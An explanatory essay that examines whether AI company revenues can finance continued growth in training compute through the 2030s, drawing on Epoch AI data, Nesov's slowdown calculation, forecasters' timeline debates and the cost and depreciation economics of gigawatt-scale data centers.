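# Whether AI revenues can finance continued compute scaling through the 2030s

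## The dispute, its history and its terms

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The compute used to train new systems has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, attributes most of that growth to higher spending. The world economy grows by only a few percent a year, so spending cannot keep growing this fast indefinitely. The expansion will slow unless AI revenues become large enough to pay for it.

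Forecasters disagree about which of these the 2030s will bring. The answer matters because many of them expect more compute to lead eventually to full automation of remote work, meaning AI that can do practically every job a person can do from a computer at home. If the money runs out first, full automation could be delayed until the 2040s or later.

### Why AI progress has followed compute

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large set of numbers. During training, chips run text through the model and adjust the numbers a little at a time, so the model gets better at predicting what comes next. With more compute, developers can train a bigger model, use more text or do both, and the model's predictions improve along a fairly regular curve that researchers call a scaling law.

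As models have become better at prediction, they have also gained useful abilities, though the two aren't the same thing. Scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, have risen by about 14% for each tenfold increase in training compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. The relation is loose, with training compute accounting for a bit less than half of the variation in scores across many different models.

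Epoch AI focuses on compute even though better algorithms also matter. It argues that the most important algorithms were the ones that let developers use more compute, and that finding new ones seems to take compute as well. But it says a key uncertainty is whether compute is the bottleneck. If it isn't, AI could improve faster than the trend implies.

### Where the growth came from

The compute in a training run is roughly a product of three things:

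compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × length of the run

Epoch AI estimated from leading models since 2018 that the number of chips used in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of the run by 1.53. Training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year. The three factors multiply to only about 3.6 because Epoch AI lacks some figures for some models. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

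In financial terms, growth in training compute comes from more spending, better price-performance and longer runs. More chips cost more, and faster chips help a budget only if their price doesn't rise in step, so the relevant measure is price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. It improves by roughly 1.4 times a year, though *AI in 2030* puts the figure at 1.3. Longer runs also add to the cost of a model, because a chip that spends an extra month on it can't be used for anything else that month. Multiplying growth in the number of chips by growth in run length gives about 2.6 times a year, close to the 2.5 that Epoch AI estimates for growth in the cost of training a frontier model.

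Training runs can't keep getting longer, because if a developer trains for too long, a rival will start later with better chips and algorithms and finish with a better model. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, give or take two years. After that, keeping training compute growing 4.2 times a year, with chips that improve 1.4 times a year, would mean using about three times as many chips each year instead of 1.7 times as many, so spending would have to grow faster even if nothing else changed.

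If spending also stalled, improvements in price-performance alone would take about twenty years to multiply compute by a thousand, compared with five years at the recent pace. Vladimir Nesov arrives at a similar date in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He argues that unless AI is a transformative commercial success by about 2029, funding can't sustain the pace, and repeating this decade's scaling will take until about 2050.

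### Some terms

Training is the process of creating a model, and inference is running it to answer requests. A developer might train a model on 100,000 chips for several months, then run inference whenever a customer asks it to summarize a contract. Training is an upfront cost, while inference costs grow with every request. The two compete for the same chips, and Epoch AI estimates that inference has used 60–80% of them. Using more inference compute on a request also tends to improve the answer, because newer models can work through a problem at length before replying.

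Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on things that last, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. If a company pays $10 billion for chips in 2026 and runs them until 2031, the whole $10 billion is capex in 2026. The company spends the cash years before it has earned it back from using the chips, which is why the dispute involves investors.

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A fast-growing company that takes in $1 billion in August has a run-rate of $12 billion, even if it earned only $6 billion over the past twelve months. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run-rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August.

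Partial automation means that AI does some tasks within jobs, or some whole jobs, while people still do the rest. For example, a coding agent might write and test a program while an engineer chooses the task and checks the result. Programming is the most prominent case, but partial automation extends to other work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers judge AI output on text-based tasks from the labor market. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate at producing work of minimally sufficient quality rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. A system with a 70% success rate can save a firm a lot of labor, but someone still has to catch the failures.

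### From a quarrel about dates to a quarrel about money

*AI Timelines* (November 2023) records a three-hour written dialogue between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI), Ajeya Cotra (of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (of Epoch AI), moderated by Oliver Habryka. Their main question was when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote, regardless of delays in adopting it. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, meaning that each thought AI was as likely as not to have this ability by then.

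Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Cotra was about how hard it would be in practice to turn an impressive model into one that could do an engineer's job. Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up AI research within a few years, a feedback loop that needs little new hardware. Cotra thought the early systems would need more scale and more tinkering than Kokotajlo expected.

Their dates also depended on what the participants called a compute overhang. Until then, AI developers had been training models on budgets that were small for a large technology company. A buyer spending that little can increase its order tenfold just by paying for it, since the chips are already on the market and other customers can go without. This stops working once AI buyers take a large share of the chip industry's output. The next tenfold increase then requires new data centers, new chip factories and more chipmaking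 machines, which take years to build. So compute can jump while the overhang lasts, but after that its growth depends on how fast the industry can expand.

Cotra expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, and gave about a 25% chance that AI able to replace remote workers would arrive by then. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before the easy increases in compute (the "overhang") ran out. Who pays for compute in the 2030s matters mainly if those increases end without transformative AI having arrived.

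By the figures in *AI in 2030*, a single frontier training run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the installed capacity of leading AI chips. The compute used in such runs was growing by a factor of four to five a year and installed capacity by a factor of 2.3, so the share was roughly doubling annually. At that rate it would reach 80% after five years. The spare capacity would therefore run out by about 2030, or sooner if developers want to keep most of their chips for customers.

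Erdil had a different reason for his estimate of 40 years. He gave about even odds that compute-centered models captured most of what matters, and said he would end up close to Cotra's estimate if he trusted them fully. His estimate was longer because of the other half of the probability, in which scaling fails to deliver and nobody has another concrete plan. In his median scenario, training runs would still grow for another five to ten years before hitting supply limits. In ten years, individual AI labs might have revenue of around $30 billion a year, and AI would be a valuable industry much like the rest of the technology sector.

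There was little discussion of finance beyond one list of things that might slow AI, which included capital markets failing to supply enough money for huge training runs.

The $30 billion figure in Erdil's scenario went out of date faster than the rest of it. Early in 2025 a reviewer commented under the dialogue that OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024 and that AI companies' revenue was tripling each year, which would bring OpenAI's to about $30 billion in 2026. Erdil agreed that things had moved faster than expected. In a reply under *AI Timelines* he called the point about revenue "particularly salient" and cut his estimate from 40 years to 30. He declined to cut it by half or more, because AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks and act on its own was still improving at about the rate he had expected. By August 2026, less than three years after the dialogue, OpenAI and Anthropic each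 had a revenue run-rate above $30 billion. A full year's revenue at that level comes somewhat later, but still far sooner than the ten years in the scenario.

By April 2025, Erdil's median estimate of the time until remote work is fully automated was down to about 20 years. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025) argues that revenue deserves attention because it at least records what customers will pay for. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do. Labor's share of the economy has hardly moved, so extrapolating it gives a century or more. In practice, most people extrapolate how impressive AI seems, but nobody knows how impressive it has to be before it can do a whole job. Extending revenue's recent growth in a straight line on a logarithmic chart gave Erdil about eight years to full automation. His median was longer because he expected the growth to slow, though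 he still gave a 30% chance of full automation within ten years.

Though a skeptic, Erdil accepts that broad automation could eventually set off explosive economic growth. He disagrees with the optimists largely about whether revenue will keep compounding until then, which anyone can check every quarter. Strong revenue figures should therefore lead him to shorten his forecast, as they did once already.

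Other forecasters have moved both ways since. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected repeated forecasts from well-known researchers. Several pushed their dates back during 2025, and then everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. Kokotajlo did both. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is narrower than the one in the dialogue. It is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

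### The optimists' argument

The case for continued scaling starts from a loop that You and Bye describe, in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and more compute makes better AI. *AI in 2030* estimates that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, and that AI labs' revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before then if it keeps tripling each year. Developers can also see at each stage whether the last round of spending paid off.

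That report stops at 2030. To carry the argument through the following decade, when the overhang is gone and each step is far more expensive, one needs all of the following:

1. **Partial automation earns large revenue.** Customers pay very large sums for AI that does part of people's work, long before it can do all of it.
2. **That revenue keeps growing.** The compute bill multiplies from year to year, so an income that is large but flat won't cover it.
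3. **Enough is left after costs.** Inference and staff have to be paid for first. Only the remainder, the operating surplus, can buy new hardware.
4. **Outside capital covers the gap.** Chips for the next model come due before that model has earned anything, so lenders and shareholders have to supply whatever the surplus doesn't.
5. **Investors wait.** They keep supplying it through years of thin or negative returns, including the bad quarters.
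6. **Money turns into chips.** Suppliers respond to larger orders with more chips and more power, and don't just raise their prices.

If all six hold, compute keeps scaling through the 2030s. The sections below test them in turn.

Some of these conditions are less certain than others. Two companies have $105 billion in run-rate revenue, so it is hard to deny that partial automation earns a lot. Erdil and the optimists disagree about whether that revenue will keep growing. The surplus and outside capital are partly interchangeable, so a company with a smaller surplus depends more on investors' patience. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a 2025 post, argues that progress will be much slower if cash for data centers has to come from the companies' own growth. Compute also can't keep scaling if the chips can't be made, however much funding is available.

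The six premises imply more compute, but they don't imply full automation, which is what most forecasters care about. Full automation also depends on the assumption that more compute will supply whatever AI still lacks. In 2023 Erdil gave that assumption roughly even odds.

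## How large spending on compute can become

To keep scaling at the recent pace, companies have to more than double their spending on compute every year. They can do this until they reach the investment ceiling, the level of spending beyond which they and their backers cannot or will not sustain that growth. Spending may still rise after that, but more slowly. For example, a company that spends $100 billion on compute one year and $105 billion the next has reached its ceiling.

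A company can't spend more than its income plus whatever lenders and shareholders will supply. It may spend much less if it doubts that a bigger system would earn back its cost. Both limits depend on revenue, so commercial success can raise them.

If spending stays flat, compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves, or about 1.4 times a year.

### A run, a system and a year of building

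Two estimates of the cost of frontier AI can differ by a factor of a hundred without contradicting each other, because one may cover a single training run and the other the computer system it runs on, or everything the industry builds in a year.

A training run uses up only part of its chips' life. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* counts only the matching share of the hardware cost, plus energy. If a $25 billion system lasts five years, a run of three and a half months uses about 6% of its life, or roughly $1.5 billion of the hardware cost.

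The developer, or a company that rents chips to it, still has to put up the whole $25 billion before the run starts. The gap between this upfront cost and the cost of a single model widens as systems grow. Even with $200 billion of hardware behind the largest runs of 2030, Epoch AI expects an individual model to cost only billions to develop when the hardware's cost is spread over its life.

The industry's annual capital spending (capex) on AI covers every company's systems, including those that only serve customers. *The semiconductor industry is showing restraint amid AI boom* (Van Gerven, 2025) reports figures from the bank UBS that put worldwide AI capex at $225 billion in 2024 and $423 billion in 2025. At the time, UBS expected $572 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2030.

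The investment ceiling applies to systems and yearly construction because both must be paid for in advance. A training run can look cheap and still need a system that nobody will fund. If the industry's spending leveled off, the number of chips in use would still grow for several years, because most would be new and few would be ready to retire.

### Nesov's calculation

*Slowdown After 2028* gives the size of training systems in calculations per second, but H100-equivalents are easier to follow. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, and a system of 1,000 H100-equivalents has the computing power of 1,000 H100s.

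| Year | Training system | H100-equivalents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 older A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7,200 | not given |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 million | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Continuation of the trend | 15 million | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, the compute in a leading system rises about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. Part of that increase comes from cheaper computing. An H100 cost about $45,000, including its share of servers, networking and buildings. Nesov expected a Blackwell chip, with 2.5 times the computing power, to cost about $55,000 on the same basis, or $22,000 per H100-equivalent. At those prices, compute per dollar grows 1.42 times a year, in line with the long-run trend.

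The rest has to come from spending. If the cost of a system goes from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, it grows by a factor of 2.35 a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then.

The 2030 figure is very sensitive to the growth rate. An Epoch AI study of more than 500 AI supercomputers found that the hardware cost of leading systems doubled every year. At that rate, $25 billion in 2026 becomes $400 billion in 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Fortune (2024) that training costs were roughly tripling each year, because compute was growing fourfold while efficiency improved only 1.3-fold. Tripling from the same starting point gives about $2 trillion in 2030.

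In the comments under the post, Nesov bases his spending ceiling of about $140 billion on today's technology giants. A company that sells something mildly useful to everyone in the world makes on the order of $100 billion a year. He thinks a single AI company with that income could plausibly afford a $200 billion project every two years, with $140 billion going to computing hardware and $60 billion to buildings, power and cooling. This ceiling assumes that AI remains an ordinary successful product. If AI gets much better, the relevant comparison becomes some portion of the global job market, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year.

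Now suppose that spending on a training system does stop at $140 billion. From 2022 to 2028, compute per system will have grown about 2,000-fold. With price-performance alone improving it, the time *t* in years needed for another 2,000-fold gain satisfies

1.4^*t* = 2,000

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*t* = ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 7.60 / 0.336 ≈ 22.6

This gives the figure of "another 22 years" and a date of about 2050. With 3.55 in place of 1.4, the same formula gives six years, which is how long the original climb took.

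The result depends much more on the annual rate than on the choice of 2,000:

| Growth in compute per year | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 3.55 times | 6.0 |
| 1.56 times | 17.1 |
| 1.4 times | 22.6 |
| 1.3 times | 29.0 |
| 1.2 times | 41.7 |

### Replies to the calculation

One commenter pointed out that much of what developers pay for Nvidia's chips is profit for Nvidia. If most of that profit went away, data centers with its chips would cost 30–60% less, so the same budget would buy more compute.

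Nesov answered with an extreme case. Suppose that 90% of the price of an H100 server is profit, and that all of it disappears. The full cost per chip then falls by about 62%, so a dollar buys about 2.6 times as much. But this can happen only once, and at 1.4 times a year a gain of 2.6 times is worth

ln 2.6 / ln 1.4 ≈ 2.8 years

out of 22.5. In a later comment he put Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of the cost of a data center, which would make the saving less than a year. He also noted that if margins fall before spending hits the ceiling, the extra compute arrives in the 2020s and the slowdown afterward looks even sharper.

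Another commenter proposed counting chips instead of dollars. The compute in a training run depends on the computing power per square millimeter of chip, the area of chip the world produces, the share of it that the run uses and the length of the run. For the next few years, the commenter expected the first three to grow by factors of 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 a year, or about 3.4 together, close to Nesov's 3.55. In the longer run, the share can't keep rising. For that period, the commenter guessed that production would grow 1.3 times a year and chips would improve 1.2 times a year, which together give growth of 1.56 times a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold gain takes 17 years.

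Nesov revised his assumption that spending stays flat, which was a larger problem than falling margins. Margins can't explain a gap between 1.4 and 1.56 that lasts for decades. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 money. Twenty-five years later, the biggest technology companies could afford around $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If the leading AI companies of 2050 can likewise spend three times his $140 billion each year, and a training system takes two years' budget, it could cost $840 billion, six times as much as the 2028 system. That moves the end date from 2050 to about 2045. Spending would grow about 1.1 times a year over the period, and multiplying this by 1.4 gives about 1.55.

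The two methods therefore give nearly the same result, though their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The commenter thought the production figure might well be 1.2, which would lower the total to 1.44 and raise the wait back to about 21 years. And Nesov expects a painful bust in the early 2030s, then faster growth from a lower base, rather than smooth growth of 10% a year.

Both still rely on chips improving at a decent rate. A third commenter doubted this, because better chips take ever more research, and chipmakers fund research from sales. If spending on chips stalls, improvement in chips might stall too, and each slowdown would worsen the other. Nesov accepted that this would make things worse, but replied that advances in chipmaking take many years and that the boom of 2022–2030 hasn't yet had time to show its effects.

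*What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presents data through 2025 showing that Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is slowing. Its main chart covers general-purpose processors. For AI chips, a slowdown in transistor counts need not slow improvements in price-performance by the same amount, since cheaper networking, better packaging and lower margins also contribute. The commenter who counted chips expected price-performance to keep improving about 1.4 times a year through 2045, but that forecast already includes a large fall in Nvidia's margins, so adding the saving from lower margins to it would count that saving twice.

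### The cost of each model generation

Some forecasters use the generation numbers of OpenAI's GPT models as units of scale rather than as names of actual products. Benjamin Todd, who writes guides to AI for people choosing careers, estimated in 2025 that on the current trajectory, training GPT-6 would cost $6 billion in 2028, GPT-7 $130 billion in 2031, and GPT-8 a couple of trillion dollars in 2034.

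A reader objected that GPT-6 would cost far more than Todd said. Each full GPT generation has traditionally used about 100 times as much raw compute as the one before. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations (FLOP), so GPT-6 should need about 2 × 10²⁹. Doing that in four months would take about 30,000 of the large racks Nvidia had planned for 2027. At $12 million each with everything included, the racks would cost $360 billion, sixty times Todd's figure.

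Part of the gap comes from comparing the cost of a training run with the cost of the system it runs on. In Todd's guide, a four-month run on about $30 billion worth of data centers counts as a $10 billion run. If the $6 billion figure was calculated the same way, this explains a factor of three in the gap.

The remaining factor of twenty comes mostly from how Todd and the reader define a generation. Todd uses effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. A developer whose algorithms need a tenth of the compute for the same result has ten times as much effective compute. The reader replied that many such improvements help only with particular abilities or stop working at larger scales, and that lasting gains are only about 1.5 times a year.

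Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concludes that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is feasible by the end of the decade if developers are willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. That amount is consistent with the reader's price for GPT-6, and developers would have a couple more years to pay it.

Even by Todd's lower estimate, each generation costs fifteen to twenty times as much as the last. Todd's $130 billion for GPT-7 covers only the training run, while the similar figure for Nesov's 2028 system covers the whole system. By Todd's convention, the system needed for GPT-7 would cost about $400 billion, and the one for GPT-8 about $6 trillion.

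### Compared with what the economy produces

US output is roughly $30 trillion a year. Erdil puts the United States at about a quarter of the world economy, which makes world output about $120 trillion.

| Amount | What it pays for | Share of US output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 billion | One training system, 2028 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $770 billion | One training system, 2030 | 2.6% | 0.6% |
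| $1.3 trillion a year | All AI building worldwide, 2030 | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| $2 trillion | One GPT-8 run, 2034 (Todd) | 7% | 1.7% |
| $10 trillion a year | Compute in data centers, mid-2040s | 33% | 8% |
| $450 trillion | One GPT-8 system, counting raw compute | 1,500% | 375% |

A $140 billion system would be a very large purchase for a company but small relative to the economy. The world could also afford a $770 billion system, but it is implausible because a single developer would have to command so much money for one project. Spread over two years, the system would cost $385 billion a year, which is 30% of what UBS expected the whole industry to spend in 2030.

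How much companies can spend on compute depends heavily on how quickly they have to find the money. OpenAI's stock of compute is worth more than $15 billion and has recently grown 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. But bigger projects take longer to plan and build. If every tenfold increase adds a year of delay, the stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2035 instead. That is 3% of US output in either case, but the slower path gives revenue five more years to grow.

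The figure of $10 trillion a year comes from Erdil, who wanted to know when AI might have enough computing power to take over most work. If current rates of improvement continue, that budget would buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second in twenty years, around ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. Erdil calls the sum generous, and he assumes it for his argument rather than predicting that anyone will spend it.

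Spending $10 trillion a year on computers for AI would be without precedent. The world invests about a quarter of its output, or some $30 trillion a year, so these computers would take a third of all investment. If the world economy grows 3% a year for twenty years, it will be 1.8 times as large, and $10 trillion will be a little under 5% of output instead of today's 8%. Investors would commit that much only if AI revenue were already comparable to a large part of the world's wages.

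Spending beyond that level would require much faster economic growth. The $450 trillion system would cost almost four years of world output. On Nesov's trend, costs rise more slowly but reach a similar scale. If the cost of a training system kept growing by a factor of 2.35 a year after 2030, it would pass $4 trillion in 2032 and $23 trillion in 2034. By 2036, one system would cost more than the world economy now produces in a year. However patient investors are, spending on this path has to slow by the mid-2030s unless AI has by then made the economy grow far faster.

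### The projections against the sites of late 2026

Nesov's projection for 2026 was close on compute and somewhat low on cost, judging by the Abilene data center, which OpenAI uses and where Oracle owns the chips. His table projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents for $22–28 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 the site had 1.02 million H100-equivalents and had cost $31.2 billion.

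He underestimated cost, and that error bears on his most important assumption. An H100-equivalent at Abilene cost about $31,000, compared with the $22,000 he expected and $45,000 in 2024. If the figures cover the same items, price-performance improved only about 1.2-fold a year over those two years, and extra spending made up the difference. Two years is too short to overturn a long-run trend, and both cost figures are estimates. Still, the table of waiting times shows how much would change if 1.2-fold became the long-run rate.

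The largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 1.48 million H100 chips and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computers. In August 2026, when the site was about a quarter smaller, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated that it had cost $35.8 billion and projected that the cost would reach $58 billion in early 2027. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, only slightly slower than the 3.55 times a year in Nesov's trend.

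So the trend has held through 2026, but the $140 billion system of 2028 is more doubtful. It would need about 5 gigawatts of power. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin that should reach 2.26 gigawatts in 2028. Abilene and Colossus 2 both cost about $38 billion per gigawatt, and at that price the Wisconsin campus would cost about $86 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, about a third of the 15 million in Nesov's table.

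In 2025, Nesov wrote in the comments that he heard too little talk of 5-gigawatt sites to be sure there would be one in 2028. He thought a 2-gigawatt site was more likely that year, and that a 5-gigawatt site might come in 2029–2031. Based on current plans, this more cautious guess looks right.

The list of planned sites may understate how much compute developers will have. Epoch AI adds a site only after construction has started. The first building at Abilene took about sixteen months to go from land clearing to full operation, so a project that breaks ground in early 2027 could still open in 2028. A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. Sites in New Mexico, Abilene and the United Arab Emirates would together give OpenAI about 8 million H100-equivalents in 2028, more than half of the projected system. But developers also need these sites to serve customers, so a training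 run may not get the full capacity of each one.

Forecasts for the industry as a whole already resemble the slow phase. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast for worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion (EconoTimes, *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*, 2026). Its new forecast for 2027 is $627 billion (456X Semi-AI, *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, 2026), so spending would grow only 14% a year from 2027 to 2030. If price-performance improves 1.4 times a year, the compute that the industry buys would grow about 1.6 times a year, nearly the rate that Nesov and his critic settled on for the period after 2028.

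456X Semi-AI attributes most of the cut to falling prices, including thinner margins at Nvidia, so buyers would get more compute for each dollar than the 1.4 implies. This is the one-time saving that the commenters predicted, and it would come before 2030. A frontier developer can also outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the industry's chips. But if SemiAnalysis is right, spending on chips will stop doubling years before it reaches 1% of world output.

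## How much AI computers must earn to pay for their successors

Spending on chips could stop doubling for two quite different reasons. The computers might earn too little to be worth buying, or they might earn a good return that still falls short of the cash needed for the next, larger purchase. Telling these apart takes six quantities:

- *K* is the value of the computers, including their buildings and power equipment.
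- *ρ* is yearly revenue per dollar of *K*.
- *m* is the share of revenue left as operating surplus.
- *δ* is depreciation, the share of their value that the computers lose each year.
- *r* is the cost of capital.
- *g* is the yearly growth of *K*.

### Profit and cash

A company whose computers are worth *K* takes in *ρK* a year and keeps *mρK* after running costs and staff. Over the same year its computers lose *δK* in value. Its investors also want a return of *rK*, since they could have put their money elsewhere. The computers are a worthwhile investment if the surplus covers both amounts:

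*mρK* ≥ *rK* + *δK*

Dividing by *K* gives the profit condition:

*mρ* ≥ *r* + *δ*

Expansion takes a different amount of money. The company has to spend *δK* to make up for lost value, and another *gK* to grow. It can pay for all of this from its own surplus if

*mρ* ≥ *g* + *δ*

which is the self-financing condition. It differs from the profit condition only in having *g* where the other has *r*.

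A savings account works the same way. An account that pays 10% interest grows by 10% a year if the owner leaves it alone. To make it grow faster, the owner has to deposit more money. An owner who wants only 5% growth can withdraw the rest of the interest. Likewise, if a company only just meets the profit condition, its investors have to add (*g* − *r*)*K* each year when *g* is above *r*, and can take out (*r* − *g*)*K* when *g* is below *r*.

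A profitable build-out can still need outside money every year, so that need doesn't show that AI is a bad business. JPMorgan expects a small group of large technology companies to have more than $900 billion of operating cash flow in 2027 and to spend over $1.1 trillion on capex (Fortune, 2026). The same business would produce spare cash if it grew slowly enough. Its shareholders might like that, but it would mean the slowdown in scaling that the optimists don't expect.

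The self-financing condition assumes that nobody takes money out of the company. A company with large debts has to earn more, because it must first pay interest out of the surplus. The growth rate *g* is measured in dollars, so at the usual rate of improvement in price-performance, doubling *K* in a year multiplies compute by about 2.8.

### An example with one gigawatt

The industry measures data centers by the electric power they can use. Suppose one gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion, 60% of revenue is left as surplus, the computers lose 20% of their value each year, and investors require a 10% return. These are illustrative round numbers, not estimates for a particular company.

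The break-even revenue is

$50 billion × (0.1 + 0.2) / 0.6 = $25 billion a year

Of this, $10 billion goes on running costs and staff, $10 billion makes up for depreciation and $5 billion is the investors' return.

If the company wants to double its computers every year without outside money, it needs

$50 billion × (1 + 0.2) / 0.6 = $100 billion a year

A company that expands from one gigawatt to two has to buy $60 billion of equipment, $10 billion to replace old equipment and $50 billion for the second gigawatt. At 20% growth, it would need to earn about $33 billion.

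| Yearly growth of *K* | Equipment to buy | Revenue needed to self-finance | Outside money needed if revenue is $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 billion | $17 billion | none; $5 billion to spare |
| 10% | $15 billion | $25 billion | none |
| 20% | $20 billion | $33 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% | $35 billion | $58 billion | $20 billion |
| 100% | $60 billion | $100 billion | $45 billion |

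A company with $25 billion of revenue earns its investors 10% in every row. In the bottom row, however, investors must supply $45 billion in the first year, $90 billion in the second and $180 billion in the third, and they receive no cash until growth slows. If the cost of a training system grows 2.35-fold a year, as in Nesov's steeper trend, *g* is 1.35 and self-financing takes about $130 billion of revenue per gigawatt.

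Halving the surplus share *m* from 0.6 to 0.3 would double every revenue requirement. Raising the cost of capital to 15% would have less effect, increasing break-even revenue from $25 billion to $29 billion and leaving the revenue needed to self-finance unchanged.

### What a gigawatt costs

The price of $50 billion per gigawatt is high for sites under construction in 2026, such as Abilene and Colossus 2, which cost about $38 billion. The broker Bernstein had estimated about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia's figure was $50–60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was probably looking ahead to later generations of hardware.

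Vera Rubin, the generation of Nvidia chips after Blackwell, costs more. The chairman of Foxconn, a large server manufacturer, estimates that a Vera Rubin data center costs $47 billion per gigawatt (Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). That price includes up to 3,557 racks of servers at roughly $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in all. The assumptions in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), imply a similar total of about $45 billion per gigawatt: about $27 billion for the chips and their servers, $15 billion for the data center, and about $3 billion for new power supply.

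Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so a more expensive gigawatt isn't necessarily a worse deal. But if customers don't pay more for the extra computing, the higher price raises the revenue the site has to earn.

The example also uses a cautious estimate of the yearly cost of owning the equipment. Epoch AI models a one-gigawatt Blackwell site run by a large American company and puts its full cost at $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, maintenance, taxes and a return on the capital. The example requires a surplus of $15 billion, mainly because it assumes a more expensive site and writes off the buildings as quickly as the chips. If a surplus of $8.5 billion were enough, break-even revenue would be about $14 billion.

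### How long chips last

The example's depreciation of 20% matches equipment that lasts five years and loses the same amount of value each year. Different lifetimes give these results:

| Useful life | Depreciation | Break-even revenue | Self-financing at 20% growth | Self-financing at 100% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | $36 billion | $44 billion | $111 billion |
| 4 years | 25% | $29 billion | $38 billion | $104 billion |
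| 5 years | 20% | $25 billion | $33 billion | $100 billion |
| 6 years | 17% | $22 billion | $31 billion | $97 billion |

Shortening chip lifetimes from six years to three raises break-even revenue by more than 60%. It raises the revenue needed to finance yearly doubling by only 14%, because a company that doubles its fleet every year spends far more on new capacity than on replacing old chips. Chip lifetimes therefore greatly affect whether the build-out is profitable, but they have little effect on how much cash it needs until growth slows.

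The table applies one lifetime to the whole site, which exaggerates the effect. Lee and Greenbaum note that companies typically write off buildings over about 20 years and power equipment over 25 or more. If chips and servers make up 60% of the cost and everything else lasts 20 years, the site depreciates by 22% a year when chips last three years and 12% when they last six. Break-even revenue is then $27 billion with three-year chips and $18 billion with six-year chips. The buildings may not stay useful for 20 years either, since Lee and Greenbaum say that some AI data centers designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

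Companies choose the server lifetimes used in their accounts, within limits. Alphabet and Microsoft now spread the cost of servers over six years, up from three in 2020, according to Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025). Amazon also moved to six years, then went back to five for some of its equipment in 2025. Meta extended the assumed life of certain servers to 5.5 years that same year, which cut its depreciation expense by $2.3 billion over nine months in which it made more than $60 billion before tax.

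The investor Michael Burry argues that the real replacement cycle for AI chips is two to three years. He estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia has replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years, based on how long they have seen them stay useful, according to the National Law Review. A critic in Fortune (2025) puts the chips' economic life at only one or two years, because Nvidia now releases a new generation every year.

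Burry's $176 billion refers to reported profit. Changing a depreciation schedule moves no cash, because the company paid for the chips when it bought them. But investors who rely on overstated profits might fund purchases they would otherwise refuse.

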